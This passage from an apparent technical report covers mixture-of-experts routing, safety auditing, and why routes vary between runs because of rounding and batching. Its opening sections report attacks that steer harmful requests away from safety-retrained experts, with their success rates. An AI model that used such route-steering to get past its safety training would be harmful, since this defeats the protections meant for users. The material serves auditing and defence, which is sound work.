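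A shared expert always runs, but this doesn't guarantee a refusal, because the routed experts add their own outputs and later training can change the shared expert too. Qwen3-VL has no shared experts, so its developers would have to change the design to use one for refusals.

### What an audit should add

Safety training cut the success rate of attack B on OLMoE from 90% to 0%, both with full fine-tuning and with RASA. With the old routes, the rate was 46% after full fine-tuning and 4% after RASA. An auditor who saw only the normal scores would treat the two models as equally safe.

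Liang and colleagues built an automated attack to steer requests away from the experts that RASA retrained. It succeeded 60% of the time against the fully fine-tuned OLMoE and 12% of the time against the RASA version.

An auditor can therefore learn more by repeating the safety test with routes held fixed. This requires both versions of the model and software that can override the router, so outsiders who can only send prompts can't do it. Such software is feasible, since *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) describes recording which experts an earlier version of a model used and forcing the updated version to use the same ones. The auditor should also run harmless requests with the forced routes, to detect general damage, and repeat the normal test, since rounding alone can change some routes.

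A good result with fixed routes would not prove that the model is safe, since RASA is still weak in long conversations. If the result were bad, that would be a reason to test new wordings and to repeat the safety tests after every later round of fine-tuning. Detectors that read router logits may also need retesting, because drift changes their inputs.

### Multimodal models

No one appears to have published a route-restoration test on a multimodal model. Llama 4 Scout accepts images, but Kim and colleagues tested it only with text.

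The closest evidence comes from Yang and colleagues, who fine-tuned Qwen3-VL and Kimi-VL on examples of good refusals and measured only the models' behaviour. They trained add-on matrices in the language model's attention layers, in the vision encoder, or in both. Qwen3-VL's behaviour barely changed. In Kimi-VL, training both parts lowered attack success from 97% to 32.5% on requests where only the combination of image and text is harmful, but raised false refusals from 3% to 28.5%. On MM-SafetyBench, which was not in the training data, attack success rose from 82% to 85%.

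Kimi-VL improved even though its experts' weights never changed. The new hidden states may have caused the router to choose different experts, or the same experts may have responded differently to the new inputs. Restoring the original routes would help distinguish these explanations.

The test should be easy to adapt, since the same image and question produce the same number of tokens before and after training. Researchers could restore the routes for image tokens only, for text tokens only, and for both. Restoring the image-token routes might make little difference in Qwen3-VL and Kimi-VL, because removal tests by Ge and colleagues suggest that these models depend little on their routed experts at image positions. Gemma 4 depends on them much more, so a shortcut through image routes would be easier to detect in that model.

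## Why can the same request take different routes on different runs?

The same request can take different routes because computers round numbers, and the rounding errors depend on the software, the chips and how many other requests a server is processing. When two experts have nearly equal scores, a rounding error can decide which one runs. When researchers ran a text model in two programs with identical weights, 94% of tokens got a different expert in at least one layer. An auditor who reruns a request may therefore examine a somewhat different computation from the one that produced the original answer.

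Most of the variation that users notice arises because chatbots usually choose each word partly at random. Once two answers contain different words, their tokens take different routes. Setting a parameter called the temperature to zero removes this randomness, because the software then always picks the most probable token. Rounding errors can still change routes, even before the model has written its first word.

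### From a rounding error to a different expert

Computers store a model's numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

Each router logit in Qwen3-VL is a sum of 2,048 products, and the hidden state used to compute it is the result of many earlier sums. Chips speed up long sums by adding several parts at once and then combining the partial results. Different software may split the same sum differently, which can change the last few digits of the result.

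Suppose a layer runs two of its four experts per token, and the router's logits for experts 1 to 4 are 2.0, 1.000, 0.999 and −1.0. The router selects experts 1 and 2. On another run, rounding lowers expert 2's logit to 0.9994 and raises expert 3's to 0.9996, so the router selects experts 1 and 3. The second selected expert has a weight of 0.27 in both runs, so the layer's output jumps when expert 3 replaces expert 2, although no logit moved by more than 0.0006.

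Errors of this size are common. In bfloat16, a widely used 16-bit number format, the closest value below 1 is about 0.996. Logits of 1.000 and 0.999 would therefore both be stored as 1, and the software's tie-breaking rule would choose the expert. A 32-bit format can store the two logits as different values, but it can't remove rounding errors already in the hidden state.

Xin (2026), in *MoE Pretraining*, confirmed that routes first change at near-ties, where the last expert selected scores only slightly higher than the next one. Xin trained small text models repeatedly from the same starting weights on the same data, varying only how the computer divided the work. After eight training steps, a few selections differed between runs. In random pairings of a changed selection with an unchanged one, the changed selection had the smaller gap between those two scores 97% to 100% of the time.

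Near-ties were also more common in models with more experts. Xin counted a selection as a near-tie if the gap was less than 1% of the spread of the token's logits. Early in training, 2.7% of selections were near-ties in the model with 8 experts per layer, compared with 23.3% in the model with 64. The number of experts selected per token also rose, from 2 to 16, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the total number of experts. The models had at most 117 million parameters, so the exact percentages may not apply to Qwen3-VL or Kimi K3, but the trend suggests that models with many small experts are the most likely to route the same request differently on different runs.

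### Repeating the training gives different experts

Small differences grow during training because an expert that processes a different token gets a different update. By the end of Xin's training runs, 92% of expert selections differed between two versions of the main model, which had 16 experts per layer. Changing a single weight by the smallest possible amount at the start had the same effect. The versions predicted text equally well overall, but their individual predictions differed about 80% as much as those of models with different random starting weights. For a dense model, this ratio was 12% with 32-bit numbers and 58% with 16-bit numbers.

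Developers who repeat a training run to check an audit may get an equally good model whose experts specialise differently. An auditor's labels for the original experts would not apply to the new model. Developers can avoid this with training software that produces bit-for-bit identical results, provided they also divide the computation among processors in the same way.

### Why other people's requests matter

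A server usually processes many requests together as a batch, and the batch's size affects how the chip splits up its sums. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines identifies changing batch sizes as the main reason servers answer the same request differently at temperature zero.

The result of a request can depend on the other requests a server processes with it. When Thinking Machines multiplied a single row of a matrix on its own, the result differed from multiplying the same row in a batch of 2,048 rows. Engineers often attribute varying results to the unpredictable order in which parallel parts of a chip finish their work, but repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data gave identical results every time. A server would therefore repeat its results exactly if it received exactly the same set of requests,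 but users can't control what other people send.

The company asked Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large text mixture of experts, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the company switched the server to batch-invariant calculation routines, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

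The experiment did not record routes, so it can't show how many of the differences began with a change of expert. Dense models vary too. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, changing the batch size and the number and type of chips altered one dense 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy by up to 9% and the length of its answers by up to 9,000 tokens. When two possible next words are almost equally probable, a rounding error can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer follows from that word. In a mixture-of-experts model, a rounding error can also change which experts each router selects.

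### How often do two programs disagree?

The best measurements of changed routes come from reinforcement learning. In this training, one program generates answers quickly, a scoring system rates them, and a second program adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The second program has to process each answer again, much as an auditor would when using research software to examine a deployed model's answer.

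*Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared routing in two programs, SGLang and Megatron, running the text model Qwen3-30B-A3B. SGLang generated answers to 2,048 mathematics problems, and Megatron then processed the same tokens with the same weights. About 10% of router decisions differed. On average, the two programs used different experts for a token in about six layers, and 94% of tokens had a different expert in at least one layer.

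If differences were equally likely in all 48 layers and independent of one another, a 10% rate would affect

1 − 0.9⁴⁸ ≈ 99%

of tokens. The lower figure of 94% means that the differences cluster somewhat, leaving some tokens with many and others with none.

Ma and colleagues also measured how much the output probabilities differed. For each token in an answer, they divided Megatron's probability by SGLang's to get a ratio ρ, then averaged

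ρ − 1 − log ρ

over about 20 million tokens, which estimates the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The value is zero if the programs agree. A ratio of 1.1 contributes about 0.005 and a ratio of 2 about 0.31, so a few large disagreements can dominate the average.

| Model | Divergence between the two programs |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, each program using its own routes | 0.00154 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Megatron using SGLang's routes | 0.00075 |
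| Qwen3-8B (dense) | 0.00064 |

Forcing Megatron to use SGLang's routes halved the divergence. This is better evidence that routing matters than the comparison with Qwen3-8B, because Qwen3-8B lacks experts but also differs from the larger model in other ways. Probabilities that differed by more than a factor of two were about ten times as common in the mixture-of-experts model as in the dense model, and using the same routes removed most of that excess.

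The 10% figure probably overstates the difference between two runs of the same program, because their calculations are more alike. It is more realistic for an auditor whose software differs from the developer's.

### Replaying a recorded route

The method in the table's second row is called rollout routing replay. The first program records which experts it selected for each token. The second program runs those experts but calculates their weights from its own logits.

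In the four-expert example, suppose the record lists experts 1 and 2, and the second program computes logits of 0.9994 for expert 2 and 0.9996 for expert 3. Without the record, it would run expert 3, but replay makes it run expert 2 at a weight of 0.27, so the output hardly changes. Replay prevents the jump between experts but not the ordinary rounding errors, so the two runs are similar but not identical.

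Ma and colleagues developed replay to keep reinforcement learning from failing. The training system *Miles v0.1* (2026) gives a simple example of the problem: a token goes to experts 2 and 7 when the model generates it, but to experts 2 and 8 during training. Training then updates expert 8, which had no part in producing the token, but not expert 7, which did. In some of Ma and colleagues' runs, training without replay eventually collapsed.

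*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes using replay to train a complete model, but other results suggest that replay isn't always necessary. Zhang, Ning and colleagues found in *Relax* (2026) that it reduced the mismatch in token probabilities by about 38% in two training systems, yet the model's scores rose in the same way with and without it. The slowdown depended on the software, with training steps taking 1.9% longer in one system and 32% longer in the other.

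### When the weights have changed as well

In reinforcement learning, routes also change because the model's weights keep changing, so exact arithmetic would not remove all routing differences. Developers often update a model several times using one large batch of answers, so by the later updates the answers come from an outdated version of the model. Some systems also keep generating answers while training continues. *Router Drift Control* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists both practices as causes of changed routes, alongside numerical differences between programs.

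Jin and colleagues prove that replaying old routes can bias training. If the updated router would select expert 8 but replay runs expert 7, expert 8 learns nothing from that token. They instead let the current router choose and discard the 8% of answers whose overall use of experts has changed the most. When Qwen3-30B-A3B trained while still generating answers, this method and a correction for changed token probabilities raised its average score on two mathematics competitions to 65.4%, compared with 59.9% for the correction alone and 60.9% for replay alone. The researchers did not test replay with the correction, so the comparison may understate what replay can do.

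*Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) views replay more favourably, based on experiments with a 30-billion-parameter mixture of experts. When the researchers used each batch of answers for several updates, they needed both replay and a limit on update size to keep training stable. With a single update per batch, a simpler correction for token probabilities worked best.

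An auditor faces a similar choice if the model has changed since it gave the answer under investigation. Replaying the old routes through the new weights tests a combination that no user encountered. This is useful for finding out whether safety training changed the experts, but reconstructing the original answer requires the original weights.

### Methods that make requests compete

In some systems, a token's experts depend on the other requests in the batch even when the arithmetic is exact. For example, if each expert accepts only a limited number of tokens, other requests can fill the expert that a token would otherwise have used. Batch-invariant routines don't remove this dependence, because it is part of the routing rule.

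Methods that make models faster can also make a request's route depend on the other requests in its batch. Even though each token may need only a few experts, a batch needs many. *XShare* (2026) reports that 64 tokens together used 95% of a layer's experts, all of which the chip had to load from memory. Its method reduces this loading by choosing experts for the whole batch. *Route Experts by Sequence, not by Token* (2025) tested a different rule that shares a fixed number of expert selections among all the tokens in a batch. Accuracy was highest when the batch size matched the one in training and fell as batches grew. An auditor of a system with such a rule needs to know which requests shared the batch, and the server's operator may be unable to disclose them without exposing other users' data.

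### What an audit should record

To repeat a run exactly, an auditor needs the same weights, input tokens, software version, number format, and type and number of chips. For an image, the resizing method must also match, because a different one changes the pixels the model receives. Batch-invariant software removes the effect of batch size, but Zheng and colleagues note that operators often turn it off to process more requests. In Thinking Machines' speed test on a dense model, a batch of answers took 42 seconds with this software and 26 seconds without it.

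vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, part of the documentation for a popular open-source program that runs language models, still describes the feature as a beta version. The developers have verified it on several text mixtures of experts, including Qwen3-30B-A3B, and on two small dense versions of Qwen3-VL with image and video input. Their list contains no multimodal mixture of experts, though they say that other models may work.

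If exact repetition isn't possible, a record of the routes is the next best thing. For 1,000 tokens in a model with Qwen3-VL's layout, the selected experts take up

1,000 × 48 × 8 × 4 bytes ≈ 1.5 megabytes,

with 4 bytes for each expert's number. Recording more information takes more space.

| Record for 1,000 tokens | Numbers stored | Size at 4 bytes each |
|---|---|---|
| Selected experts | 384,000 | 1.5 MB |
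| Selected experts, and the logit gap at the cut-off in each layer | 432,000 | 1.7 MB |
| Selected experts and their weights | 768,000 | 3.1 MB |
| All router logits | 6,144,000 | 24.6 MB |

The logit gaps are worth storing because they show which selections a rounding error could have changed. The full logits must be stored if a detector of harmful requests reads them. Even the smallest record takes about 1.5 terabytes for a million requests of this length, so operators may prefer to keep records only for a sample of requests or for those that a safety filter has flagged.

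vLLM's *Routed Experts Replay* describes a feature that records the selected experts for both the prompt and the answer. It uses 2 bytes per expert, which halves the storage, and reduces the number of tokens processed per second by about 2%. But it doesn't return the weights or logits. The record can also have gaps. If the server reuses stored results for a prompt it has already processed, the record marks those tokens as missing, and if the server interrupts a request and resumes it later, the earlier routes are lost. A replay, as *T1* (2026) warns, is only as good as the record.

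Rounding is a smaller problem for statistics that cover many tokens. If 10% of router decisions change and each change replaces one of the eight selected experts, about one selection in 80 is different. That would hardly affect a count of which experts process mostly images. Rounding matters much more when an auditor wants to know which experts produced one particular answer, or when researchers compare routes before and after safety training. Those researchers should first compare two runs of the same model to find out how much routes differ when the model hasn't changed.

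### Who can get the routes?

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can record its routes, but people who use a model through an interface depend on its operator to provide them. With vLLM, the operator has to turn on recording when starting the server, and each response can then include the expert numbers along with the text. An operator who uses vLLM and is willing to share routes can therefore give them to outside auditors without much technical difficulty.

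Outsiders can't reliably work out the routes from the model's answers. Jin and colleagues point out that two experts may produce the same output for a token, so the word probabilities are identical whichever one ran. If the weights are public, outsiders can process the answer again on their own computers and record the routes, but these may differ from the original routes as much as SGLang's and Megatron's differed from each other.

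### Do images make routes less stable?

No published work appears to measure how often rounding changes the routes of image tokens. Ma and colleagues used mathematics problems in text form. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on images, audio and video, but tested replay only on a text model. In *Miles v0.1*, the component that records routes over multi-turn conversations can't yet handle images.

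Image tokens might have more near-ties than text tokens. In the two multimodal models that *FastMMoE* measured, the router spread its weight more evenly over the selected experts for image tokens, which means those experts' logits were closer together. If the logits around the cut-off are also closer together, rounding would change more selections. Changed routes would probably affect answers more in Gemma 4 than in Qwen3-VL, because Ge and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL relies much less on its routed experts for image tokens.

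Researchers could measure this by running both models on the same images in two programs and counting the changed expert selections separately for image and text tokens. Both programs should receive identical output from the vision encoder, because rounding inside the encoder would otherwise add differences. Replaying the recorded routes for image tokens alone would show how much of the difference in the answers comes from changes in their routing.
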